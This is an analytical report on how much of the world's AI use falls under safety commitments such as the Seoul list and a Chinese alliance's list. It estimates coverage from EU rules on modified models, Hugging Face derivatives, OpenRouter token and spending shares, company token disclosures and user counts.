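Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, so a modifier would have to use more than 1.3 × 10^25. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, that would cost about $9 million. The usual estimate of training compute, 6 × parameters × tokens, gives an easier way to state the rule. If the modifier retrains all the parameters, their number is the same on both sides and cancels out:

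tokens used for the modification > (tokens used to train the original model) ÷ 3

Meta used 15.6 trillion tokens, which puts the limit at 5.2 trillion. Suppose that a company fine-tunes the model on a billion tokens, about as much text as 7,500 long books. It uses:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × 10^9 = 2.4 × 10^21 operations

That is about 5,200 times too little to make the company a provider under the compute test.

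The limit is lower for modifiers who do not know the original model's compute and cannot estimate it. It is a third of 10^25 operations if the original model counts as posing systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models. The table compares Llama with an unnamed 1.7-billion-parameter model that the European Commission uses as an example.

| Original model | Original training compute | One-third limit | New tokens needed | New tokens needed if the compute were unknown |
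|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 5.2 trillion | 1.4 trillion |
| 1.7-billion-parameter model | 3.7 × 10^23 | 1.2 × 10^23 | 12 trillion | 3.3 trillion |

The smaller model has the higher token limit because its developer trained it on more text (36 trillion tokens). In both cases, a developer that keeps its training compute secret makes the rule stricter for people who modify its model.

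Almost no derivative comes near these limits. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission expects modifiers to become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and the guidelines describe the test as mainly forward-looking. A modifier who passes the limit has to document only the modification and its training data. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the modifier takes on the full duties to notify the Commission, evaluate the new model and reduce its risks. The Commission justifies this by arguing that the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification would change the risk. By the same logic, the original developer should be able to foresee at least some of the effects of smaller modifications.

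Compute is a poor test for the changes that matter most to safety, because a small fine-tune can remove safeguards or, as Technology's Legal Edge reports, change a model's abilities. The one-third figure is only an indication, so the Commission could still decide that such a change was significant, but it would have to justify that decision for each model.

Merging creates a different problem, because the guidelines count the training compute of all the models in a merge toward the total for the result. On a literal reading, averaging two models that each took 6 × 10^24 operations to train produces a model with a total of 1.2 × 10^25, which is above the EU's systemic-risk threshold. Neither original model was above the threshold, and averaging them takes almost no computing.

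Under the guidelines, control of the weights may also be an important factor in deciding who modified a model when a customer fine-tunes it through the developer's own service. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports similar advice in a later set of answers from the EU's AI Office.

The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to restrict a model's access to the market and fine its provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).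 Providers of models on the market before August 2025, including Llama 3.1 and the first Qwen3 models, have until August 2027 to comply.

### Who makes derivatives, and from what

Alibaba's models are by far the most popular starting point for derivative models. In March 2026, Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 derivatives of its Qwen models, more than for Google's and Meta's models combined. Counting every model tagged Qwen raises the figure above 200,000.

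Lambert and Brand measure each model family's monthly share of new derivatives. The table shows how quickly the shares have changed.

| Origin of the base model | Earlier share of new derivatives | Share in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China, all developers | 10% (November 2023) | 70% |
| Alibaba's Qwen | 1% (January 2024) | 69% |
| Meta's Llama | 44% (August 2024, its peak) | 11% |
| Europe, all developers | 58% (January 2024) | 4% |

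If both Chinese figures are right, Chinese developers other than Qwen's, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, together accounted for about 1% of new derivatives. That is possible, since DeepSeek's best-known models are so large that few people can afford to fine-tune them. But Lambert and Brand also describe Qwen's share since May 2025 as "40% or more" and growing slowly, so 69% may be unusually high, perhaps because Qwen3.5 was released that month.

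These shares come from the base_model tag on a model's Hugging Face page, which names the model it derives from. Lambert and Brand count a derivative if it has more than five downloads and its tag names one of the models they track. They leave out copies in GGUF and the similar MLX format because these are usually repackaged rather than retrained.

The method misses derivatives whose pages don't name a parent, and models that companies fine-tune for their own use and never publish. It may also miss a fine-tune of a fine-tune, if the tag names only the immediate parent and that model is not on the list. Spam, on the other hand, inflates the count. Lambert and Brand found that it explains most of an unusual peak in Qwen derivatives in June 2024, the month in which they first rank Qwen as the leading base model.

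A count of derivatives also gives a model with six downloads the same weight as one with six million, so it doesn't measure use. About half of all models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 downloads.

Studies of model family trees come closer to measuring use. Laufer et al. and Horwitz et al. mapped how models on Hugging Face descend from one another, and *Economies of Open Intelligence* combined such a map with download records. Its annotators recorded the parents of popular models by hand because the site's data often lack them. For some of its results, the study credits each download to the developer of the model's earliest known ancestor. Downloads of an adapter for a fine-tuned version of Qwen, for example, are credited to Alibaba.

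The study calls this recursive model attribution. It works less well for merged models, because it credits each download entirely to the parent listed first on the model's page. A merge of Llama and Qwen would count as covered on the Seoul list if its maker listed Llama first.

Most people who make and distribute derivatives are not on any commitment list. Models uploaded by independent users accounted for 17% of Hugging Face downloads before 2022 and 39% in 2025, while companies' share fell from about 70% to 37%. Lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, three groups that mainly convert other developers' models into convenient formats, accounted for more than 22% of recent downloads, and none of them is on any of the five lists.

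### Three counting rules

There are three simple ways to treat a derivative in a coverage figure:

- **Inherit:** it counts as committed if the developer of the original model signed.
- **Exclude:** it counts as uncommitted if anyone other than the original developer made it.
- **Follow the modifier:** it counts as committed only if whoever modified it signed.

The invented market from earlier shows how they differ. A and C have signed and B has not. B's models and their derivatives account for 75% of downloads, and C's account for 25%. Suppose the downloads divide as follows.

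| Version | Share of downloads | Inherit | Exclude | Follow the modifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's own models | 45% | No | No | No |
| C's own models | 20% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hobbyists' quantized copies of B's models | 12% | No | No | No |
| Hobbyists' fine-tunes of B's models | 10% | No | No | No |
| A's fine-tunes of B's models | 8% | No | No | Yes |
| Hobbyists' quantized copies of C's models | 3% | Yes | No | No |
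| Hobbyists' fine-tunes of C's models | 2% | Yes | No | No |
| **Nominal coverage** | | **25%** | **20%** | **28%** |

The argument for inheriting commitments is that the original developer did nearly all the training. The billion-token fine-tune of Llama used less than a hundredth of a percent of Meta's compute, so Meta could already have tested most of what the new model can do. Similarly, the EU guidelines do not treat small modifications as new models. But inheriting also gives C credit for a version that somebody made specifically to remove C's safeguards, and that C may never have heard of.

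Excluding derivatives avoids this mistake and fits the wording of the commitments, which cover signatories' own models. It is the right choice for a cautious lower bound. But it treats a quantized copy the same as a fine-tune with its safeguards removed. If everyone switched from C's original files to smaller copies that behave the same way, coverage would fall by 20 points with no real change in safety.

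Following the modifier puts responsibility on whoever decided to release the new version. A must test its fine-tune of B's model before publishing it, even though B promised nothing. This rule gives the highest figure in the example only because A is so active. In practice, most modifiers are individuals or informal groups, which the lists of companies and governments were never meant to include, so the rule would usually give about the same result as excluding derivatives. The rule also requires identifying the makers of many thousands of models.

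Combining rules fits the commitments better than using any single rule. Quantized and repackaged copies can inherit the original developer's status, since that developer tested almost the same model. Fine-tunes, adapters and merges can take the status of whoever made them. In the example this gives 20 + 3 + 8 = 31%, because it counts every version that behaves much as it did when a signatory released it. Analysts who can't tell the kinds of derivative apart from their data can report a range, using the results from letting derivatives inherit the original developer's status and from excluding them.

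A rough version of that range is possible for the Seoul list. Signatories had about 43% of downloads of original language models by March 2026. Suppose that versions by other people make up 22% of all downloads, the share of the three repackaging groups. Suppose also that 25% to 30% of those versions derive from signatories' models, as Lambert and Brand's figures for February suggest. Coverage is then:

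- inherit: 0.78 × 43% + 0.22 × (25% to 30%) = 39% to 40%
- exclude: 0.78 × 43% = 34%

The 22% covers image models as well as language models, and Lambert and Brand count derivatives rather than their downloads, so both results are approximate. The higher result is more sensible here, because the three groups mostly change a model's format and precision. The choice of rule matters more when the Seoul and Chinese lists are combined. Coverage of original models on the two lists is at least 93%, and excluding other people's versions would lower that minimum to about 73%.

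## Token traffic on API routers

API routers count the tokens that open and closed models process for the same customers. These counts help measure how much people use both kinds of model, whereas downloads show only how far open-weight models have spread. The best-known router, OpenRouter, publishes its counts every day.

Seoul signatories' models processed 27% of the tokens handled by OpenRouter's ten most used models in the thirty days to 7 December 2026. Models from signatories of the Chinese alliance's commitments processed 84%, mostly because of DeepSeek. Across all models, the Seoul signatories' share was probably nearer 35%, and their share of spending was probably higher still. However, router traffic is a small part of all AI use, and router customers are unusually sensitive to price.

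### How a router works and who uses one

A company that builds an app on Claude normally opens an account with Anthropic and writes its software to fit Anthropic's API, the interface programs use to send requests to a model. Switching to another developer can mean opening a second account and rewriting some of the software. With a router, the company needs only one account and one request format. The company names a model in each request, and the router passes the request to a provider that runs that model, then returns the answer and charges for the tokens. Sacra's *Chinese models drive OpenRouter growth* puts OpenRouter's fee at about 5%.

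The provider that runs a model may not be the company that made it. Many start-ups use Chinese models through paid hosting companies to keep their users' data in the United States, according to WNYC's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models*. OpenRouter's rankings credit the tokens to the model's maker, which makes them easier to match to the lists of companies that signed commitments.

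For each request, OpenRouter logs the model, the provider, the timing, the number of tokens in the prompt and the answer, and whether the model used a tool. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed such records for more than 100 trillion tokens in *State of AI*, a study by OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. They did not see any of the text, so to learn what people were doing they used a classifier that OpenRouter ran on about 0.25% of prompts, from customers who had agreed to this in return for a discount. They inferred each customer's region from the billing address, so a German office whose American parent company pays the bill counts as American.

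OpenRouter's public rankings add prompt and answer tokens together and exclude requests that customers keep private. They rank a model's free version separately from its paid one. OpenRouter's market-share chart counts requests instead of tokens.

Sinolytics' *China's cheap AI flood* points out that OpenRouter's customers are more often independent developers and cost-conscious start-ups than large companies. A bank that buys all its AI from one supplier has little reason to pay for a router.

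### Why the Chinese share ranges from 13% to 73%

Like the download estimates, published figures for OpenRouter describe countries, not commitments. They look contradictory until one checks what each is a share of.

| Period | Chinese models' share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 – November 2025 | 13% on average, from 1.2% to nearly 30% | All tokens (counting only Chinese open-weight models) |
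| January 2026 | 72.7% | Tokens of the month's ten most used open-weight models |
| February 2026 | 61% | Tokens of the ten leading models of any kind |
| 8 February – early July 2026 | 30–46% | Tokens used by American companies |
| Mid-July 2026 | 58% | Tokens used by American companies |
| August 2026 | Over 60% | All tokens |
| 30 November – 6 December 2026 | At least 57.6% | All tokens |

The 2025 figures come from Aubakirova and colleagues, and the January figure comes from Lambert and Brand. Most of the apparent increase is due to the change of denominator. Open-weight models had about a third of all tokens in late 2025. If that was still true in January, and the top ten were typical of open-weight models, Chinese models had 72.7% of a third, or about 24% of all tokens, which is below their share in their best weeks of 2025.

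The February figure of 61% in *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter* (Gülen, 2026) is the Chinese share of tokens among the top ten models only. If the top ten had half of all tokens, the Chinese models among them would have about 30% of the total, and smaller Chinese models would add to that.

The figures for American companies come from CNBC, as cited by Quartz (2026). Chinese models accounted for only 4.5% of these companies' tokens in the first half of 2025. More than half of OpenRouter's usage comes from outside the United States, so the worldwide share can be higher or lower than the American one. For example, if American companies account for 45% of tokens and use Chinese models for 40% of theirs, while everyone else uses them for 47%, the worldwide share is 44%. Digital Today gives a minimum for the worldwide share around that time. In the week to 15 June, three Chinese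 models, from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Xiaomi, accounted for 12.6 trillion of 47.1 trillion tokens, or 27%.

The July figures are harder to reconcile. 华尔街见闻's *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增*, a Chinese financial news item, puts Chinese models at 58% of American companies' token usage and says the share briefly reached 63% in the first week of the month. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* gives a similar figure, but Quartz reported a peak of 46% on 7 July. Either the share jumped by 17 points in about a week or the two counts define American companies differently. By August, Fortune (2026) put Chinese models at more than 60% of all traffic and American ones at about 30%, down from roughly 70% a year earlier.

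In the latest weekly figures, seven Chinese models in the top ten had 57.6% of 235 trillion tokens and three American models had 9%, according to 央广网's *中国大模型调用量连续32周霸榜，DeepSeek拿下两项第一* (2026), a Chinese news report. The other third went to models outside the top ten, which the report does not divide by country, so the Chinese share could be anything from 58% to 91%.

Leaving out the smaller models also makes ratios between countries unreliable. For the week of 23–29 November, EconoTimes' *China's AI Models Record 165.94 Trillion Token Calls as Global Volume Rises* (2026) gives American models 13.9 trillion tokens, while 央广网 gives them 18.3 trillion, most likely because one count included a model the other left out. China's total is about twelve times the American one using the first figure and nine times using the second.

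### Coverage by routed tokens

OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* names the ten most used models over the thirty days to 7 December. Together they processed 631 trillion tokens. Grouping them by developer gives:

| Developer | Tokens (trillions) | Share of the ten | Seoul | Chinese alliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (two models) | 387.7 | 61% | No | Yes |
| Zhipu (two models) | 67.7 | 11% | Yes | Yes |
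| Tencent | 56.6 | 9% | No | Yes |
| OpenAI | 32.9 | 5% | Yes | No |
| Anthropic | 32.2 | 5% | Yes | No |
| Moonshot AI | 18.5 | 3% | No | No |
| MiniMax | 18.3 | 3% | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia | 17.2 | 3% | Yes | No |

Nominal coverage is 27% on the Seoul list, 84% on the Chinese list and 97% on the two together. It is 13% for the White House accord and 10% for both the EU Code and the Paris Call. Zhipu and MiniMax signed the Seoul commitments, so treating every Chinese developer as uncommitted would reduce Seoul coverage to 13%, about half the correct figure. Neither company had published a safety framework by December 2025, so coverage is also 13% when only Seoul signatories with a published framework are counted.

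These figures cover only the top ten models. Weekly totals suggest that OpenRouter handled roughly 950 trillion tokens in the same thirty days, so about a third went to other models. The Seoul commitments would cover 18% of the platform's tokens if none of those other models came from signatories and 51% if all of them did. The lower figure is implausible because Google, a signatory, received 17.6% of requests in the first week of December, even though none of its models was in the top ten. If signatories' models handled half of the remaining tokens, which is a guess, coverage would be about 35%.

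A single month's figures can also be unusual. In the thirty days to late October, Xiaomi ranked fifth on OpenRouter and the Shanghai start-up StepFun ranked ninth. Neither is on any of the five lists, and together they accounted for 14% of the top ten's tokens. By December both had dropped out of the top ten, leaving Moonshot as the only uncommitted developer in it, so coverage on the combined lists rose.

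Many of the leading models are cheap, light "Flash" versions, which may fall short of the Seoul definition of frontier AI.

### Agents and long requests

The Seoul list's share is much higher when measured by requests. Its signatories received at least 59% of OpenRouter's text requests in the week beginning 19 October: Google 20.1%, OpenAI 18.5%, Zhipu 10.7%, Anthropic 5.5%, and Mistral and MiniMax 2% each. In about the same week, signatories had 45% of the tokens among the ten most used models. The Chinese list covered at least 46% of requests, largely because DeepSeek received 26.5%.

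The difference arises partly because the request figures include models outside the top ten, and otherwise because of the length of the requests. OpenRouter handled 8.16 billion requests in the week to 6 December, averaging about 29,000 tokens each, up from roughly 6,500 a year earlier. DeepSeek's requests averaged almost 40,000 tokens, even counting only the tokens of its two leading models, while everyone else's averaged at most 24,000.

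Agents are the main reason that requests have grown so long. An agent works through a task in steps, and at each step it usually sends the model everything that has happened so far. Suppose that an agent begins with 5,000 tokens of instructions and code, and each step adds 1,000. Over 30 steps, its prompts come to:

30 × 5,000 + 1,000 × (0 + 1 + … + 29) = 585,000 tokens

A person would have to ask 585 questions of 1,000 tokens each to match it. Aubakirova and colleagues found that programming rose from about 11% of tokens in early 2025 to more than half by November, and that programming prompts often exceeded 20,000 tokens. The share of tokens covered by safety commitments therefore depends heavily on which models programmers choose for their agents.

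Whether an agent should get that much weight depends on the harm. An agent that takes 30 steps has more chances than a chatbot to delete a file or break into a system while nobody is watching, but not 585 times as many, because most of its tokens are the same text sent again. For bad advice to individual users, requests are a better measure than tokens. Token counts are not quite comparable even between models doing the same job, because some models write longer answers and each divides text into tokens differently.

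### Coverage by spending

Chinese open-weight models cost 60% to 90% less than the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Justin Summerville, a data specialist at OpenRouter quoted by Quartz. *Open models cost a fifth of closed ones* (The Stochastic Parrot, 2026), an automated analysis of 358 models in OpenRouter's catalogue, found that the median price of closed models was 5.6 times that of open-weight models. That is a discount of 82%, which is within Summerville's range.

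If cheap models have a share s of tokens and cost a fraction r of what the others cost, then:

cheap models' share of spending = (s × r) ÷ (s × r + 1 − s)

With 60% of tokens, they would have 38% of spending at a 60% discount (r = 0.4) and 13% at a 90% discount (r = 0.1).

The effect on the Seoul list is more complicated because Zhipu and MiniMax have made the commitments and charge low prices. A rough estimate for the top ten in December sets the price at 1 for OpenAI and Anthropic and at r for every Chinese developer. It gives no weight to Nvidia's model, which is free.

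| Measure | Seoul list | Chinese list |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 27% | 84% |
| Estimated spending, Chinese models 60% cheaper | 35% | 75% |
| Estimated spending, Chinese models 90% cheaper | 61% | 44% |

The Seoul figure could be higher still. Sinolytics compares DeepSeek V4 Flash, at $0.28 per million output tokens, with Claude Opus 4.8, at $25, or 89 times as much. If that ratio applied to all Chinese models in the top ten, Seoul coverage by spending would be 93%, but it almost certainly doesn't, because Chinese models differ widely in price and OpenAI and Anthropic sell cheaper models than Opus.

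Actual spending figures are available for particular tasks. The largest is implementing software, which accounts for 16.2% of all spending on OpenRouter. 陈 (2026) reported in *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* that Claude Opus 5.5 received 22% of the spending on this task, followed by Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro with 10.1%. DeepSeek's main model had about ten times as many tokens as Opus over the month to December but was not in the top two by spending. Moonshot's second place shows that an uncommitted developer can compete for well-paid work.

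It is less clear how much low prices caused the shift towards Chinese models. Aubakirova and colleagues compared models across the platform in 2025 and found that models priced 10% lower had only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. At that rate, a model 90% cheaper than another would have 12% to 16% more tokens. But expensive models tend to be better, which attracts customers and hides much of the effect of price.

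Individual customers' decisions suggest a stronger effect. Lindy, a San Francisco start-up with 25 employees, was spending more on model use than on salaries. In June 2026 it moved from Claude to DeepSeek and cut the cost by about 95%, according to 凤凰网's *美国企业开源AI支出89%流向中国模型，调用量连续28周超美国* (2026), a Chinese news report. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase made Zhipu's GLM 5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 the default models for its engineers, and its AI spending fell by almost half while its token use kept growing. Lindy's switch and Coinbase's use of Kimi took tokens away from Seoul signatories, but Coinbase's use of GLM did not.

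OpenRouter's income suggests the same, though the estimates are hard to reconcile. In *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, Asplund estimates that revenue per token fell by about 60% while token volume nearly tripled, which would raise revenue by only about a fifth. But the same article reports revenue growth of 29% a month for four months, which would almost triple revenue. The figures probably cover different periods.

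### Free and anonymous models

Developers sometimes offer a new model free for a few weeks, and router customers can switch to it by changing one line of code. In one week in late October, the free version of MiniMax M3.1 Flash processed 12.6 trillion tokens, the fourth-highest total, and Nvidia's free Nemotron 3 Ultra processed 5.5 trillion. Both companies are on the Seoul list. Without these two free versions, coverage among that week's top ten would have been 35% instead of 45%.

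Analysts often exclude periods when a model is free. Aubakirova and colleagues left xAI out of a chart of programming requests because it had been giving away a popular model. The tracker behind *OSS models decisively overtook Proprietary models in market share* excludes Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro from 18 March to 2 April 2026 for the same reason. These exclusions make sense in a study of commercial success, but a free model can do as much harm as a paid one, so coverage for a given week should include free use. Leaving it out is useful for judging whether the coverage figure will last.

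Anonymous models are a bigger problem because outsiders can't check whether an unknown developer is on a commitment list. Companies use routers to test unreleased models under invented names, which OpenRouter labels "stealth". One such model, Space Bunny Alpha, was the third most used in the thirty days to late October, with 46.9 trillion tokens. Seoul coverage of the top ten was 29% if its developer had not signed and 40% if it had. Sometimes the developer is identified later. In August, Z.ai confirmed that it had built the anonymous Ox Alpha, as Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) reported.

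### Customers who choose to use a router

Even a perfect count of OpenRouter's traffic would cover only people who use a router. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) notes that the data exclude developers' own APIs, cloud platforms, consumer apps and models that companies run on their own machines. Few firms buy AI through routers, according to figures in Fortune from Ramp, a company that handles business spending. In July 2026, 6.1% of Ramp's AI-buying customers paid for any platform that serves open-weight and Chinese models, up from 4.5% in January.

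A survey by the investment firm Menlo Ventures helps separate the effect of price from that of who uses routers. It covered nearly 400 AI managers at American companies with combined AI spending of more than $4 billion. According to 凤凰网, open-weight models received 4% of these companies' spending on models, and 89% of that went to Chinese companies, so Chinese open-weight models received about 3.6% of the total. By comparison, Chinese models had 55% of tokens on OpenRouter in the week of 2–8 November.

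By the formula above, at a discount of 60% to 90%, 55% of tokens would account for 33% to 11% of spending. Price can explain much of the difference, but even 11% is three times the survey's 3.6%. The rest is probably mainly due to different customers, since OpenRouter serves small developers around the world and Menlo asked managers at American companies. The 3.6% also excludes any Chinese models whose weights are not public.

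OpenRouter's token figures therefore probably understate coverage on the Seoul list for American businesses as a whole. They are more useful for seeing which way price-conscious developers are moving, and data from Vercel, which runs a similar service, show the same trend. Daily tokens for GLM 5.2 on Vercel grew about 27-fold in the model's first full week, the fastest adoption Vercel had recorded in 2026, according to 许 in *便宜又能打！美国企业越来越爱用中国AI，OpenRouter平台占比一度达到46%*. The number of customers using the model grew about 80-fold, so the increase did not come from a few heavy users.

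## Company disclosures, user counts and surveys

Most AI use never passes through a router. Companies publish occasional totals for this traffic, but each counts something different.

In June 2026, OpenRouter handled about 1% to 3% of the tokens that companies and the Chinese government had disclosed. Developers on the Seoul list probably handled between a quarter and a little over half of all tokens, and reached between half and three-quarters of AI users. Adding the Chinese alliance's list raises both shares to roughly 85% or more. The token estimate is much weaker than the user estimate because it relies on assumptions about chips as well as disclosures.

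### Tokens per day

Some companies report tokens by the minute and others by the day, month or year. Google's parent company, Alphabet, gave a rate of nearly 32 billion tokens a minute through its APIs for the third quarter of 2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. Converted to a daily figure:

32 billion × 1,440 minutes = 46 trillion tokens a day

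ByteDance reported over 180 trillion tokens a day for its Doubao models in June, according to 证券时报's *两年增长1500倍，豆包大模型，最新发布* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. China Telecom's chairman gave a figure of over 120 trillion tokens for the whole of October, or about 4 trillion a day, in a speech cited by 杨 (2026) in *中国电信董事长柯瑞文：10月Token调用规模超120万亿*.

The figures for OpenAI and Microsoft are older. Yang (2026), in *How China overtook the US in AI token usage*, puts OpenAI at 8.6 trillion tokens a day in October 2025 and Microsoft at over 500 trillion in the first half of 2025. The Microsoft figure comes from a summary of its July 2025 results, and the company's financial year ends in June, so it may cover twelve months instead of six. The table allows for both periods.

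| Company | Period | Tokens per day | What the total covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | June 2026 | 180 trillion | All use of Doubao models |
| Google | July–September 2026 | 46 trillion | Requests through its APIs |
| OpenRouter | 23–29 November 2026 | 36 trillion | Requests to all developers' models |
| OpenAI | October 2025 | 8.6 trillion | Requests through its API |
| China Telecom | October 2026 | 4 trillion | Model calls on its services |
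| Microsoft | Year or half-year to June 2025 | 1.4–2.8 trillion | Requests through its cloud |

Google's total leaves out the Gemini app and the AI summaries in Search, so it understates how much text Google's models process. ByteDance's total seems to include its own apps. Chinese public clouds handled 1,944 trillion tokens in 2025, and ByteDance's cloud handled 49.5% of them, or 2.6 trillion a day. Doubao use grew more than tenfold in the year to June 2026, so it was up to 18 trillion tokens a day in June 2025. If that month was typical, cloud customers accounted for only about 15% of Doubao's tokens.

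According to the same cloud figures, ByteDance's competitors together handled about 2.7 trillion tokens a day on Chinese public clouds in 2025, so Alibaba's cloud cannot have averaged more than that. This limit does not cover usage from Alibaba's consumer app or its foreign customers.

### Cached text, video and internal use

A company's token total can be several times larger if it includes cached input. An agent sends much of the same text again at every step, and providers store that text to save work. In the earlier example of an agent that works for 30 steps, the prompts came to 585,000 tokens, but only 34,000 of those were new. A company that counts cached input would report 17 times as many prompt tokens as one that doesn't. ByteDance charges 6 yuan per million tokens of new input to Doubao 2.1 Pro and 1.2 yuan per million tokens of cached input, but it announced a single total without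 separating the two.

Video inflates totals even more. Yang, who teaches strategy at the business school CEIBS, thinks AI-generated video is the main reason ByteDance's total is so large, since one video can take tens of millions of tokens. At 20 million each, 4.5 million videos a day would account for half of Doubao's use. This is Yang's interpretation, not a breakdown from ByteDance, whose cloud president cited programming and agents as well as video. If Yang is right, comparing ByteDance's tokens with OpenAI's partly compares video with text. The Seoul commitments cover general-purpose frontier models, which may not include video generators.

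A developer's own staff can also be heavy users. Epoch AI found in October that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at API prices, had been doubling roughly every month. It makes sense to leave out staff use when measuring coverage of everyday use by the public, but it matters more for risks inside the laboratories.

Growth rates without totals are of little use here. Tencent said that Hunyuan 3 had 68 times as many token calls in its first week as Hunyuan 2 had, but that total could be large or small depending on how much people used Hunyuan 2.

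### China's national total

Chinese official sources give two very different totals for the country's daily AI token usage in June 2026. TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) takes its figure of 500 trillion from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. 人民日报's *截至今年6月，中国日均词元调用量已突破五百万亿* (2026), an article in the Communist Party's main newspaper, repeats the figure. CCID, a research institute under the industry ministry, put the June total at just over 175 trillion in a report published on 31 October.

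The lower figure is less than ByteDance alone reported for the same month. Part of ByteDance's total may come from users abroad, or CCID may leave out some kinds of use, such as video. The higher figure is hard to reconcile with earlier reports. In March, the head of China's National Data Administration gave a national total of 140 trillion a day, and in April ByteDance reported 120 trillion for Doubao, which left about 20 trillion for everyone else. If the June total was 500 trillion, everyone else's use had grown 16-fold in about three months, to 320 trillion, while Doubao's had grown by half.

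Growth on that scale is less likely than a difference in what the March and June totals include. For example, the 500 trillion might include models that companies run on their own servers. CCID's number looks more like a continuation of the March series, since both sources describe an increase of more than a thousandfold since early 2024, whereas a rise to 500 trillion would have been more than 3,500-fold.

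The methods may become clearer, since the National Data Administration said in November that it would improve the standards for metering and billing tokens. Until then, 180 trillion tokens is a reasonable minimum for China and 500 trillion a reasonable maximum.

### How much of the traffic OpenRouter carries

News reports often present OpenRouter's totals as global totals. For example, *中国AI大模型词元调用量连续稳居全球首位* (袁, 2026) gives OpenRouter's 46.7 trillion tokens as the global total for the week of 15–21 June, but ByteDance's models processed nearly four times as much in a single day.

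That week's traffic comes to 6.7 trillion tokens a day. Google's API was handling about 33 trillion a day in the second quarter, judging by its 40% growth in the third. Together with the older figures for OpenAI and Microsoft, the known traffic was:

- with 180 trillion for China: 180 + 33 + 9 + 2 = 224 trillion, of which OpenRouter carried 3.0%
- with 500 trillion for China: 500 + 33 + 9 + 2 = 544 trillion, of which OpenRouter carried 1.2%

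Both percentages are too high as shares of all AI use, because the known traffic leaves out ChatGPT, the Gemini app, Claude and much else.

OpenRouter has grown quickly since June. EconoTimes reported that it handled 252 trillion tokens in the last full week of November, or 36 trillion a day. That is 5.4 times the June rate and more than three-quarters of the rate Google's API handled in the third quarter. If the rest of the known traffic grew tenfold a year, as Doubao's did, it increased about 2.6-fold over the same five months, and OpenRouter's share doubled to between 2.5% and 6%. That share is still small, but a study of programmers' agents would now need to account for it.

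### Daily, weekly and monthly users

User counts prevent one agent from outweighing hundreds of conversations, but companies count users over different periods. A monthly count includes everyone who opened the app at least once that month, so it is at least as large as the weekly count, which is at least as large as the daily one.

The Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in the third quarter of 2026, Rijo reported, up from about 650 million a year earlier. Doubao had more than 200 million users a day in the first half of the year, according to 凤凰网科技's *豆包大模型的日均tokens调用量达到180万亿* (2026), another Chinese news report. These figures do not mean that Gemini has five times Doubao's audience. To convert a daily count:

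monthly users = daily users × 30 ÷ (days per month on which the average user opens the app)

Doubao has 600 million monthly users if they open it on 10 days a month, and 300 million if they open it on 20. OpenAI usually reports weekly users for ChatGPT, so its figure needs a similar conversion before it can go in the same column as Gemini's.

Even counts for the same period can't be added together, because many people use several chatbots. Suppose that of 100 people, 60 use only Gemini, 20 use only DeepSeek and 20 use both. Gemini would report 80 users and DeepSeek 40, for a total of 120. Google's share of that total is 67%, which isn't a useful figure. Google is a Seoul signatory, so 80% of the people use a signatory's model at least sometimes, and 60% use nothing else. For a risk such as bad medical advice, the right figure could be 80% or 60%, depending on which chatbot people ask about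 their health.

ByteDance says that more than 700 million smart devices carry Doubao, including more than 7 million cars. The number of devices differs from the number of users because many owners will have two or three of these devices, and some may never use the feature.

The China Internet Network Information Center found that more than 700 million people in China, over half the population, were using generative AI by the middle of 2026. This national figure counts people who use several apps only once, which makes it more useful for measuring coverage than any company's figure.

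### Coverage by users

Google does not offer Gemini in mainland China, so few people can be among both Gemini's billion users and China's 700 million. That is enough for a first estimate, treating everyone in China as a user of models from outside the Seoul list:

1,000 ÷ (1,000 + 700) = 59%

People outside China who use ChatGPT, Claude or Meta AI but not Gemini would raise this figure, since all three developers signed at Seoul, while those who use only DeepSeek or another non-signatory's model would lower it. The table shows how much each group could change the figure. Its last column assumes that a tenth of users in China use only models from developers on neither list, such as Moonshot, and that the rest use a developer on the Chinese list.

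| Assumption about users outside China | Seoul list | Seoul and Chinese lists |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion use signatories' models | 59% | 96% |
| 2 billion use signatories' models | 74% | 97% |
| 1 billion use signatories' models, 200 million use only DeepSeek | 53% | 96% |

The two starting figures are not fully comparable, because Gemini's is a count of monthly accounts, while the Chinese figure may include people who use AI less than once a month. A stricter definition of a user would lower China's 700 million and raise the coverage calculated from the Seoul list.

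### Coverage by tokens

Adding up disclosures gives a much lower figure. In the June comparison, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft together account for about 44 trillion tokens a day. That is 20% of the known total if China's total is 180 trillion, and 8% if it is 500 trillion. But ByteDance's total seems to include consumer apps, while the figures for the three American companies do not, and Anthropic, Meta and xAI are missing. These percentages are therefore well below the true coverage.

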